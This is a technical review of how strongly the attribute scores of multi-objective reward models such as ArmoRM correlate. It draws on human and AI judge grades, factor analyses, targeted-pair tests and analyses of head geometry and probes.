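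How much the errors overlap depends on the true correlation $r_T$ between what the annotators collectively mean by the two attributes. With $r_E$ for the correlation between the errors,

$$0.943 = 0.92\, r_T + 0.08\, r_E$$

If $r_T$ is 1, the errors correlate at about 0.3. At the other extreme, if an annotator's errors on the two attributes always match, $r_T$ is 0.94. So there is some halo, or something that looks like it, but removing it would leave the correlation between the two attributes at 0.94 or above. A model trained only on helpfulness grades would still learn most of what the correctness grades contain.

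The calculation assumes that the published grade is a plain average of three ratings, that all annotators are equally reliable, and that different annotators make independent errors, any of which may not hold. The last assumption is doubtful because NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, selected for agreement. They used up to five annotators for an answer and kept the three who agreed most, then dropped prompts on which the remaining helpfulness grades differed by more than two points. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. Kappa was only 0.47 in the initial collection and about 0.71 for both attributes before the last filter. This selection makes the ratings look more reliable than they are, so the real ceiling is probably below 0.92 and the errors probably overlap more than calculated. With a kappa of 0.47, the ceiling would be 0.73 and the errors would have to correlate at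 about 0.8 or more, but the lower limit on $r_T$ would fall only from 0.94 to 0.92.

HelpSteer provides a second, rougher test. A single annotator graded every attribute of an answer. If those annotators were as reliable as the final ones in HelpSteer2, independent errors would limit the correlation between helpfulness and correctness to 0.79. If they were only as reliable as those in HelpSteer2's first collection, the limit would be 0.47. The observed correlation was 0.85, above both limits. Shared error is therefore easier to see in HelpSteer than in HelpSteer2, as one would expect if it arises within individual annotators and partly averages out across several.

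An annotator can make related errors on two attributes without being swayed by an overall impression. For example, one who wrongly believes that a true statement is false will lower correctness and, reasonably, helpfulness too. The calculation also misses any halo effect that all annotators share. If a confident tone wrongly convinces all three that an answer is accurate and useful, the calculation counts their agreement as reliability, and only an outside check of the facts could reveal the mistake.

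The low correlation for verbosity is also weaker evidence against a halo effect than it looks. An annotator who likes a response has a reason to grade it higher for coherence, which is a merit, but not for verbosity, which only measures how much detail it contains.

### One factor for correctness, completeness and style

AI models produced the ratings for most of ArmoRM's objectives, including UltraFeedback's honesty objective. Several studies have examined how such AI judges rate answers on separate criteria, but they used different answers from the ones ArmoRM learned from.

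The most detailed factor analysis is in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). It uses Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, a judge model compares a language model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The researchers had GPT-4o give a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, converted the verdicts to grades from 1 to 5, and analysed 12,000 judgements. Because each grade compares two answers to the same prompt, much of the variation between prompts cancels out. The researchers also told the judge not to mix criteria, for example by letting completeness affect its verdict on correctness.

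They kept three factors and named them quality, accuracy and brevity. The table shows each criterion's loading on each factor and the share of the criterion's variance that the three factors explain.

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
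| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |
| Share of total variance | 41% | 12% | 11% | 64% |

The 41 per cent for quality understates how much the criteria have in common. Feuer and colleagues used varimax rotation, which favours factors with a few large loadings and many small ones. This makes the factors easier to name but tends to split a general factor across several of them. The correlation between two criteria can be recovered by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. Correctness correlates with completeness at about 0.85 and with style at 0.81, and completeness correlates with style at 0.90. The first principal component of the matrix of recovered correlations accounts for 56 per cent of the variance.

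So GPT-4o graded three of the five criteria almost as if they were one. Conciseness correlated slightly negatively with completeness and style, at about −0.28. Feuer and colleagues found safety's low correlation with the other criteria troubling and concluded that it measures something almost entirely independent. A more mundane explanation is that the benchmark has many programming problems, so few of its questions raise safety issues. They also report nearly identical safety scores for most of the models they tested, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

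The correlations change when scores are averaged over questions. Feuer and colleagues compared whole models instead of single answers, using a panel of four judges. Across models, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. A model that tends to write better answers gets better grades on most criteria, and the variation from one answer to the next averages out. Reward models learn from grades given to single answers, so correlations between model averages are a poor guide to the correlations in those grades.

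They also altered the best-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the overall score by 13 per cent, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 per cent. Sarcasm is a much larger change, since it affects every sentence and the false fact affects only one. Still, a judge whose overall score depends this much on tone could easily let tone affect its grades for correctness too.

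### Factor collapse in later judges

In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) apply the same five criteria. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They call this factor collapse, meaning that supposedly distinct criteria have become interchangeable. The caption reporting these correlations does not specify whether answers or models were ranked. If models were ranked, the correlations would be inflated in the same way as the averages in the 2024 study.

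The judges produced all their grades in one response, which might itself make the grades more correlated. Feuer and colleagues tested this by asking for each criterion's grade separately. The raw scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed the same, so they concluded that joint scoring did not cause the correlation. This doesn't quite follow, because models could keep the same ranking on every criterion while the grades of individual answers became much less correlated.

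Another of their results does not fit a simple halo effect. If one impression determined both the grades and the final verdict, the grades should predict the verdict well. GPT-4o-mini's grades explained 74 per cent of the variance in its verdicts, close to the 73 per cent for HelpSteer's annotators. But the figure was only 55 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and between 10 and 29 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the settings. Much of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts must therefore come from considerations outside its grades, or from noise.

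In their position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which AI judges followed their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. They add that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. If so, careful definitions may do little to keep the grades distinct.

A more recent study by the analytics company Dimension Labs, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026), used GPT-4.1 to estimate customers' satisfaction from 8,880 support conversations. The model gave separate scores for overall satisfaction, the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. In the 3,310 conversations with all five scores, overall satisfaction correlated with the outcome at 0.94, with the agent at 0.85 and with effort at −0.84. A composite of all five scores correlated with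 customers' own ratings at 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the overall score alone. The composite was simple, though, and fitted weights might have done slightly better.

Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that they cannot separate two causes of the high correlations. A contact that goes well tends to go well in every respect, and a single model scoring one transcript tends to keep its scores consistent. But the scores sometimes differed in sensible ways. One customer had bought a product for twenty years until the latest purchase made their pet ill, and GPT-4.1 gave the agent 5 and the product 1. In 4.8 per cent of conversations, the agent scored well and the product badly. A single score would mislead in such cases, which can occur even when correlations are high.

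### Counting the directions in judges' scores

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in a judge's scores. Humans and AI judges graded health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The human grades required all four components, while three or fewer were enough for eleven of the fourteen AI judges without extra training.

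This result is milder than it sounds. Suppose a judge's scores vary equally on all four criteria, and only accuracy and completeness are correlated, at 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.2. The first three make up 95 per cent of the total, so three components suffice, even though three of the criteria are uncorrelated with one another. A judge can also need one fewer component because it gives nearly everyone the same grade on one criterion, since Mukherjee and colleagues did not standardise the scores. The typical judge's scores had less than half the spread of human scores.

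Noise has the opposite effect on the human grades, inflating the number of components they appear to have. Random error differs between criteria, so it adds variance along every component and makes the grades look more varied than the judgements behind them. The health grades came from a pool of fifteen annotators, and the AI judges' scores correlated with them at only 0.09 on average. With agreement that low, a fourth human component could be either a real distinction that the AI judges miss or error.

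### Are AI judges more prone to halo than people?

Sunkavalli compared the two directly, with twelve AI judges and 2,377 student essays. For each marker, a statistical model estimated how good each essay was, how strict the marker was and how hard each sub-score was to earn, and used those estimates to predict every sub-score. Sunkavalli then subtracted the predictions from the actual sub-scores and measured halo as the average correlation between the remainders for different sub-scores.

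In the first comparison, the AI judges showed more halo than trained human markers, averaging 0.26 on Portuguese essays against the humans' 0.15 on English ones. But the essays, languages and scoring schemes all differed, so Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score two of the English sets on the same traits as the human markers. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. The judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 on the first set, where the two humans had 0.36 and 0.47, and from 0.27 to 0.58 on the second, where the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

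Estimates of human halo depend on which raters the statistical model includes, so they don't establish that AI judges have less halo than people. The same human markers had halo values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the AI judges. A likely reason is that the eleven AI judges dominate the estimate of an essay's quality. A human who rates an essay higher than they do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo even if the human is right. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and found no credible evidence that AI judges exceed the human range.

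A simpler experiment in the same audit needs no comparison with people. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each part of the Portuguese marking scheme in a separate request. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with drops for five of the six judges. The essays and judges were the same, so roughly half of the leftover correlation came from producing the sub-scores together. The rest may come from an overall impression that the judge forms again in every request, or from a real similarity between the skills, which the statistical model failed to remove.

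This evidence suggests that how a dataset's makers collect grades can affect how distinct the attributes look. HelpSteer's annotators graded all five attributes of an answer in one sitting, which makes a halo effect most likely. CodeUltraFeedback has only one grade for each answer. A readability grade may still partly reflect whether the code works, but this can't be checked from the dataset because it has no second grade for the same answer.

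## How closely do the trained scores track one another?

ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence correlate with one another more strongly than the human grades they were trained on do, while its complexity and verbosity scores have almost no linear relation to helpfulness. The best measurement comes from *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* by Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), who wanted to predict which pairs of attributes a language model can improve at the same time.

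They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the more helpful answers in HelpSteer, and Alpaca-7B on those in UltraFeedback. Each model then answered 400 held-out prompts, and ArmoRM scored the answers. The table compares the correlations between these scores with those between the original grades. The last column gives the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt, excluding ties, in which the more helpful answer had the lower grade on the other attribute.

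| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, original grades | Correlation with helpfulness, ArmoRM's scores | Pairs in which the grades conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3% |
| HelpSteer coherence | 0.63 | 0.91 | 7% |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.24 | 0.10 | 20% |
| HelpSteer verbosity | 0.26 | −0.16 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 0.70 | 0.88 | 16% |
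| UltraFeedback honesty | 0.64 | 0.85 | 18% |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.62 | 0.81 | 19% |

The table has no entry for correctness with coherence, but their correlations with helpfulness, 0.98 and 0.91, mean that they must correlate with each other at 0.81 or more. The first principal component of ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores therefore accounts for at least 93 per cent of their variance on these answers, so the three are close to being a single score.

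### Why the scores correlate more than the grades

Random error in the grades could explain the whole increase. A regression cannot predict annotators' random errors, so the scores do not include them. If HelpSteer's annotators were as reliable as those in the final HelpSteer2 data and made unrelated errors, a true correlation of 0.91 between helpfulness and coherence would appear as only 0.53 in the grades, below the actual 0.63.

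The heads' failure to detect some qualities may also raise the correlations. If ArmoRM often can't distinguish true statements from false ones, its correctness score must depend on features such as fluency and completeness, which also predict helpfulness. The two scores would then correlate more strongly than correctness and helpfulness themselves do.

The choice of answers also affects the correlations. About 40 per cent of the HelpSteer model's answers contained a repeated sequence of four words, and an answer that keeps repeating itself deserves low grades for helpfulness, correctness and coherence alike. Each prompt had only one answer, so the correlations are pooled across prompts and may differ from those among answers to the same prompt.

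The scores for complexity and verbosity correlate less with helpfulness than the grades do. Random error cannot explain this, since removing it raises correlations. The answers themselves are a likelier explanation, because verbosity goes with poor quality where long answers are often repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez fine-tuned the model again on shorter examples only, the correlation was −0.07 for verbosity and 0.18 for complexity, while those for correctness and coherence changed by 0.001. With 400 answers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is safest to treat all four of these small values as close to zero.

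As Tsoi and Dönmez acknowledge, ArmoRM was trained on both datasets, so the prompts resembled those in its training data, though the answers were new. The scores could track one another less closely on unfamiliar material.

### Correlated scores can still move apart

Tsoi and Dönmez also trained language models towards two attributes at once, with an adjustable weight on each, and used ArmoRM to score 400 answers from every model. This tests the scores differently because the training changes the answers on purpose.

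Average helpfulness and correctness scores differed by at most 0.015 on ArmoRM's scale from 0 to 1, across all the models and generation settings that Tsoi and Dönmez tried for this pair. Helpfulness rose from 0.621 to as much as 0.702, and correctness rose from 0.636 to as much as 0.706.

Verbosity did not track helpfulness. Training with most of the weight on longer answers raised the average verbosity score from 0.420 to 0.625 but hardly changed helpfulness, which went from 0.621 to 0.618. If one general factor drove both scores, an increase of that size in verbosity should have moved helpfulness too.

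Training with most of the weight on UltraFeedback's truthfulness score had a less expected result. Although truthfulness had correlated with helpfulness at 0.81, its average fell from 0.602 to 0.507 while helpfulness rose from 0.430 to 0.463. The trained model's answers were more than twice as long, and 89 per cent of them contained repeated sequences. Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new answers from both the original and trained models with a penalty on repetition. Helpfulness now rose from 0.442 to 0.543, and truthfulness still fell slightly, from 0.595 to 0.570. They trained each model only once, so this small fall could be chance. But a high correlation among one model's answers did not guarantee that the two scores would move together when the answers changed.

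### An audit of all nineteen scores

One audit covers all of ArmoRM's scores, but it is a weak source. A single author submitted it to the discussion forum LessWrong in 2026, and the forum's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written or edited with a language model. The audit also has a problem with the names of the heads.

The auditor took the first 800 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose either the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. ArmoRM gave each of the 1,600 answers nineteen scores, and the auditor computed rank correlations between them, which compare the order of the answers, not the sizes of their scores. The average correlation across the 171 pairs of scores was 0.454, ignoring signs, and 25 pairs were above 0.7. Helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.943, and complexity with verbosity at 0.773. The auditor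 concluded that the scores formed about five clusters.

The average correlation sets a minimum for the first principal component. If every correlation were positive, the first eigenvalue would be at least as large as for nineteen scores that all correlate at 0.454:

$$1 + 18 \times 0.454 = 9.17$$

The first component would then account for at least 9.17/19, or 48 per cent, of the variance, against about 5 per cent if the scores were uncorrelated. But some of the correlations may be negative, in which case this minimum doesn't apply. A weaker minimum holds whatever their signs. The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so the first eigenvalue is at least $1 + 18 \times 0.454^2$, or 4.71, which is 25 per cent of the variance.

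The nineteen scores have a good deal in common, but a component that explained half the variance would still leave the other half for other components. This part of the audit doesn't depend on the names of the heads, since relabelling the scores would not change the average.

The auditor lists heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but none of these is among the nineteen objectives on the model card by Wang and colleagues, which include the Prometheus score and code style. It is therefore unclear which outputs the audit's other labels, including "safety" and "honesty", refer to, and what the five clusters contain. Only the results for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity can be used by name, because these names match the card's first five objectives, all from HelpSteer.

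Tsoi and Dönmez's measurements don't include the correlation between complexity and verbosity, but the audit found it to be 0.773. If we combine this with their figures and treat the small correlations between the two groups as zero, the five HelpSteer scores have one component with about 57 per cent of the variance and another with about 35 per cent. The first is overall quality and the second is how long and demanding an answer is. This estimate is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation from two sets of answers. But even if the true correlation between complexity and verbosity were only 0.5, the second component would still be prominent, with 30 per cent of the variance.

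### Testing the heads on targeted pairs

The audit's most useful experiment tests ArmoRM on targeted pairs, which are pairs of answers whose human grades in HelpSteer2 differ by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on each of the other four. A head passes on a pair if it gives the higher score to the answer with the higher grade on the head's attribute, so guessing would succeed half the time. The last column shows how often the same heads picked the answer that people preferred in HH-RLHF.

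| Head | Accuracy on its own targeted pairs | Accuracy on HH-RLHF choices |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.950 | 0.390 |
| Complexity | 0.857 | 0.380 |
| Coherence | 0.671 | 0.469 |
| Helpfulness | 0.670 | 0.429 |
| Correctness | 0.645 | 0.445 |

The verbosity result, from 200 pairs, is hard to reconcile with a single factor. The two answers in each pair had similar grades for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so a head that measured only general quality should have done little better than chance. Complexity did nearly as well, though on 35 pairs, and the auditor's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.97. The verbosity and complexity scores have a correlation of 0.773, so they may be hard to tell apart, but neither measures only general quality.

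The other three heads did much worse on their own attributes. On the 200 helpfulness pairs, several heads beat the helpfulness head. The best, "engagement", scored 0.720, and three more, including "safety" and "instruction following", scored 0.710. The auditor took this as evidence that the model cannot separate helpfulness from other kinds of merit.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The gap between 0.720 and 0.670 is ten pairs out of 200, which could easily be chance if the two heads ranked more than about 26 of the pairs differently. The higher score is also the best among eighteen rival heads. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the helpfulness head has no visible advantage on helpfulness.

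The pairs are also less reliable for these attributes. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness grades correlate at 0.94, so two answers rarely differ by two points on one and by no more than one point on the other. Selecting such pairs also selects for annotators' mistakes. If the two attributes were identical, every such pair would result from error, and no head could be expected to rank them correctly. Low accuracy here could mean that the heads are redundant, that the grades are wrong, or both.

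### Why the results on HH-RLHF look so different

On the HH-RLHF pairs, all five heads fell below chance. The auditor had set a pass mark of 65 per cent, and only one of the nineteen heads reached it. On RewardBench 17 did, and on ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, with no attribute held constant, the auditor counted 18. (The last count is doubtful, because the audit's own figures put four of the five HelpSteer heads below the pass mark on those pairs.)

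A targeted pair tests whether the verbosity head scores the wordier answer higher, whereas an HH-RLHF pair tests whether people chose the answer with the higher verbosity score. An accuracy of 0.390 on HH-RLHF means that people chose the answer with the lower score 61 per cent of the time. The head may still have measured verbosity accurately in every case.

The helpfulness head's 0.429 looks worse because some of the choices were based on helpfulness, but the makeup of the sample may explain it. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, people picked the less harmful answer, which may be a refusal or a deflection while the rejected answer does what the user asked. A sound helpfulness head should often favour the rejected answer in such a pair. The auditor meant the sample to mix both kinds of choice but took the first 800 pairs without shuffling. The training data appears to begin with the harmlessness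 comparisons and, if so, most or all of the sample came from them. That would explain the low scores on helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, but not why the head labelled "safety" scored only 0.520.

The contrast is clearer on RewardBench, where the heads that passed averaged 0.79, while complexity scored 0.504 and verbosity 0.539. Knowing which answer is longer or more demanding does not help identify the better one on that test, whereas most of the other scores do. The scores divide the same way in the correlations.

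ArmoRM came out shortly before HelpSteer2 and wasn't trained on it, but HelpSteer2 is still not a fully independent test. Wang and colleagues fitted the five heads to about 35,000 examples from HelpSteer, and NVIDIA collected both datasets using the same five attributes and the same scale from 0 to 4. High accuracy on HelpSteer2 therefore shows that a head has learned NVIDIA's definition of an attribute and can apply it to new answers, but not that its scores would match those of different annotators with other instructions. HH-RLHF is a more independent test because Wang and colleagues used it to train the gating weights but not the heads.

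### Correctness is hard to predict from the text

Other methods show the same pattern as the targeted pairs. *BoRP* (2026) presents a method that predicts grades by regression from a language model's internal state, and compares it with four alternatives on HelpSteer2. The method's predictions correlated with the human grades at 0.76 for complexity and 0.70 for verbosity, but only 0.57 for coherence and 0.55 for correctness. All five methods predicted complexity better than correctness, and verbosity better than coherence.

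Noisy grades can't explain *BoRP*'s lower correlation for correctness than for complexity. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed much more about correctness than about complexity. Given the reliabilities calculated from their agreement, even a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared judgment would correlate with the grades at no more than 0.83 for complexity and 0.96 for correctness. *BoRP* comes close to the limit for complexity but reaches little more than half of it for correctness.

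The difference makes sense because anyone can see from the text alone whether an answer is long or uses advanced language, but judging its correctness may require knowing the subject or checking a calculation. A model that lacks the knowledge will instead score correctness by how competent the answer looks, which would make ArmoRM's correctness and helpfulness scores nearly identical.

*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) applies a related test to AI judges. It divides texts into those whose true score on one attribute is close to their true scores on the others and those where it is not. A judge that assesses the attribute on its own should be about equally accurate in both groups, while one influenced by the other attributes will be less accurate where the scores diverge. The paper found this influence to be pervasive among AI judges. Comparing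 the groups requires care because their true scores can also differ in spread, which by itself changes a correlation.

### Two other models with five scores

The model QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scores answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on a benchmark of 8,298 pairs of answers. In each pair, people had chosen the answer that was more helpful and better suited to a described user. The researchers recorded how often each score was higher for the chosen answer.

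| Questions | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the user, all | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Specific to the user, easy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| General, all | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The scores' near-identical overall accuracy does not by itself show that they reflect a single factor, because equally accurate scores can disagree on many pairs. Two scores that each pick the chosen answer 70 per cent of the time could agree on every pair, or on as few as 40 per cent of pairs if they never make a mistake on the same one.

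Unequal accuracy is more informative. On the easy user-specific questions, the verbosity score was right 14 percentage points more often than the coherence score, so the two must have favoured different answers on at least 14 per cent of those pairs. These pairs often compare a personalised answer with a generic one, and personalised answers tend to contain more detail. Helpfulness and correctness stayed within two points of each other at every level of difficulty, as expected of near duplicates.

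Tao and colleagues also found that all five scores had little correlation with people's choices, and concluded that the five attributes don't cover personalisation. That may be true, but pooled correlations understate how well a score ranks answers. If scores are normally distributed, a score that is higher for the chosen answer 70 per cent of the time has a correlation of only about 0.35 with the choice. If the variance of average scores across prompts is also three times the variance among answers to a single prompt, the correlation drops to about 0.18, even though the ranking is just as accurate.

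More recently, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, came closer to directly testing whether a model's scores are distinct. They trained a model with separate heads for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. As in ArmoRM, the heads learn from the hidden states of a frozen Bradley-Terry model. Two AI models graded every training answer from 1 to 5 on all five attributes, and each head learned to predict the average of the two grades for its attribute. The heads use states from six layers, both at the end of the answer and averaged over its tokens, so they have much more information than ArmoRM's heads, which use a single state.

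Wang and colleagues tested the heads by making answers worse on one attribute at a time and rescoring them. In each case, the matching head's score fell the most. Each head's score also correlated most strongly with the AI grades for its own attribute. The researchers conclude that the model separates the five criteria.

This rules out five identical heads, but the heads could still share a large general factor. Suppose a factual error lowers the accuracy score by 0.50 and the other four by 0.45 each. Accuracy would drop the most, but most of its drop would be common to all five heads. If the other scores fell by only 0.05 each, the heads would be nearly independent. The size of the other drops therefore matters more than which score drops the most.

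## Are the attributes separate directions inside the model?

ArmoRM's nineteen head directions are nearly perpendicular, even though many of its scores rise and fall together. The evidence comes from the same audit as the score correlations, a rejected forum post. The audit's head names are doubtful, but neither result below depends on them. The auditor compared the heads' weight vectors, each 4,096 numbers long, and reported an "orthogonality gap" of 0.038, where 0 would mean that all the heads are exactly perpendicular. Across the 171 pairs of heads, the cosines between the vectors explained 28 per cent of the variation in the score correlations.

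The audit gives no formula for the gap. If the gap is the average absolute cosine, it is about three times the 0.0125 expected for random directions. If it is the average squared cosine, a typical cosine is about 0.2. Either way, the heads overlap more than random directions do, but as a group they clearly don't point in the same direction.

An average over 171 pairs can be low even if a few pairs are close together. If 0.038 is the average absolute cosine and 161 pairs overlap no more than random directions, the other ten could have an average absolute cosine of 0.45. The five HelpSteer heads form ten pairs, and of these, helpfulness and correctness are the most likely to be close.

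Every correlation depends on both the hidden states and the heads, so it can't be divided into a share for each. The 28 per cent therefore doesn't support the auditor's conclusion that most of the correlation originates in the hidden states rather than the heads. The low figure does show that the hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, since otherwise the cosines would match the correlations.

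### Why nearly perpendicular heads are weak evidence

Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular too, with cosines of around 0.016. Even a tiny overlap between two directions can make their scores correlate strongly if the hidden states vary a lot along that overlap.

For example, let two heads have weight vectors of length 1. Each has a weight of 0.2 on one shared direction, and the rest of each vector is perpendicular to the rest of the other. Their cosine is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 0.04, close to the reported gap. If the hidden states vary equally in all directions, the scores also correlate at 0.04. If the variance along the shared direction is 100 times as large as elsewhere, the correlation is

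$$\frac{0.04 \times 100}{0.04 \times 100 + 0.96} = 0.81$$

Fitting the heads to noisy grades pushes them further apart. Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's heads by linear regression on frozen hidden states, which gives

$$w_j = S^{-1} c_j$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and $c_j$ holds the covariance of each coordinate with the grades for attribute $j$. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ amounts to dividing by the variance in each direction. Where the hidden states barely vary, this greatly magnifies random errors in the grades. With $n$ answers, $d$ dimensions, an error variance of $\sigma^2$ in the grades and a variance of $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, the expected errors are roughly

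$$\text{in the weights: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d}\sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k} \qquad\qquad \text{in the scores: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d}$$

The first is the squared length of the error in the weight vector, and the second is the variance this error adds to the scores. Small values of $\lambda_k$ increase the squared length but don't affect the added variance.

Comparing only the weights of two heads can wrongly suggest that they measure different things. Suppose two heads learn the same quality from separate sets of 35,000 answers, each about the size of HelpSteer. Quality accounts for half the variance in the grades, and random error accounts for the other half. The hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, one of which carries the quality, and 0.01 in each of the other 3,996. The fitted heads then have a cosine of about 0.07, but their scores on new answers correlate at about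 0.88.

A regression that penalised large weights would reduce the effect. The effect should also be weaker among the HelpSteer heads, whose errors are related because they learned from the same answers, rated by the same annotators. It should be stronger for the five code heads, each of which had only about 10,000 examples for estimating 4,096 weights.

### Probes that recover a head's own score

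The auditor also trained a probe for each head, using logistic regression to predict from the hidden state whether an answer scored above or below that head's median. Accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with 0.87 for helpfulness, where guessing would give 0.50. The auditor concluded that the model had learned something real for each head.

The result shows much less than that, because a head's score is already a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. A linear probe given the whole hidden state and enough data could therefore recover the split perfectly, even for a head with random weights.

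Accuracy fell short of 1 largely because the auditor first compressed the hidden states to 50 principal components, which kept 79.8 per cent of their variance. A head with random weights would, on average, have about that share of its score's variance in those components. If scores are normally distributed, a prediction that correlates with the score at $r$ falls on the correct side of the median with probability

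$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = \sqrt{0.798}$, this is 0.85, so a meaningless head would do about as well as the helpfulness head and better than the worst of the nineteen. The worst head's 0.74 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.68, which suggests that the 50 components capture only about half of its variance. It must depend heavily on directions in which the hidden states vary little.

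A similar circularity affects an experiment in the *reward-lens* study, which adds increasing amounts of a concept direction, such as agreement or verbosity, to the hidden state of the single-score model Skywork-Reward. The reward rises in a straight line, which the study treats as strong evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. But adding $\alpha v$ to the input of a linear head changes the output by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, so apart from the effect of the final normalisation step, a straight line is almost inevitable. For all six concepts, the slope is 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine between the concept direction and the reward head, as this arithmetic implies.

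Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet the cosines of their directions with Skywork's reward head were both positive (0.26 and 0.25). Both directions probably contain a common component that has little to do with either concept.

### Comparing ArmoRM with a single-score model

The main results in *reward-lens* (April 2026) compare ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward on about 695 RewardBench pairs, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. Depth in the table is the fraction of the network's layers completed when the gap between the preferred and rejected answers first reaches half its final size.

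| Measurement | Skywork-Reward, one score | ArmoRM, nineteen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between four quality directions | 0.53 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| Overlap of the most important components across qualities | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Depth for helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Depth for safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Depth for correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Depth for verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

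ArmoRM appears to treat the four qualities more differently than Skywork does, and *reward-lens* attributes the differences in depth to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. That explanation is doubtful, and it cannot be right for the cosines.

Each of the four quality directions is the direction in which final hidden states move as answers improve on that quality. The method that *reward-lens* describes starts from pairs of answers for each quality. It subtracts the rejected answer's final hidden state from the preferred answer's, averages the differences over the pairs and scales the result to length 1. Skywork has only one head, so the four directions are not the weights of separate heads.

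A head's weights can point in a very different direction from the average difference between its high-scoring and low-scoring answers. For a head with weights $w$, that difference points along $Sw$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and two heads have the perpendicular weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their average differences point along $(9, 1)$ and $(9, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. The high cosines in *reward-lens* are therefore compatible with the audit's nearly perpendicular heads. Both results would follow if the hidden states varied mostly along a few shared directions.

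ArmoRM's training on attributes also cannot explain why some of its cosines are lower than Skywork's. The quality directions depend only on the hidden states, and Wang and colleagues froze the network that produces those states before fitting the nineteen heads. That network had learned a single Bradley-Terry score, as Skywork had. The difference in cosines must come from something else, such as the preference data or the version of Llama. A fairer test of the nineteen heads would compare ArmoRM with its parent model, which the model card lists as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

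#### The same components for every quality

The second row of the table shows how much the qualities overlap in which parts of the network contribute most to the reward. The final hidden state is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of 64 components, one attention block and one feed-forward block in each of 32 layers. Multiplying a component's output by the head's weights gives its contribution to the reward, a calculation called attribution. *reward-lens* lists the top ten components for each quality, then compares two lists by dividing the number of components on both by the number on at least one.

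Skywork's top-ten lists share nine or ten components (overlaps of 0.82 to 1), and ArmoRM's share six to eight (0.43 to 0.67). Two random lists would share one or two. ArmoRM, like Skywork, therefore uses largely the same components for all four qualities. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the top ten for at least 192 of the 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

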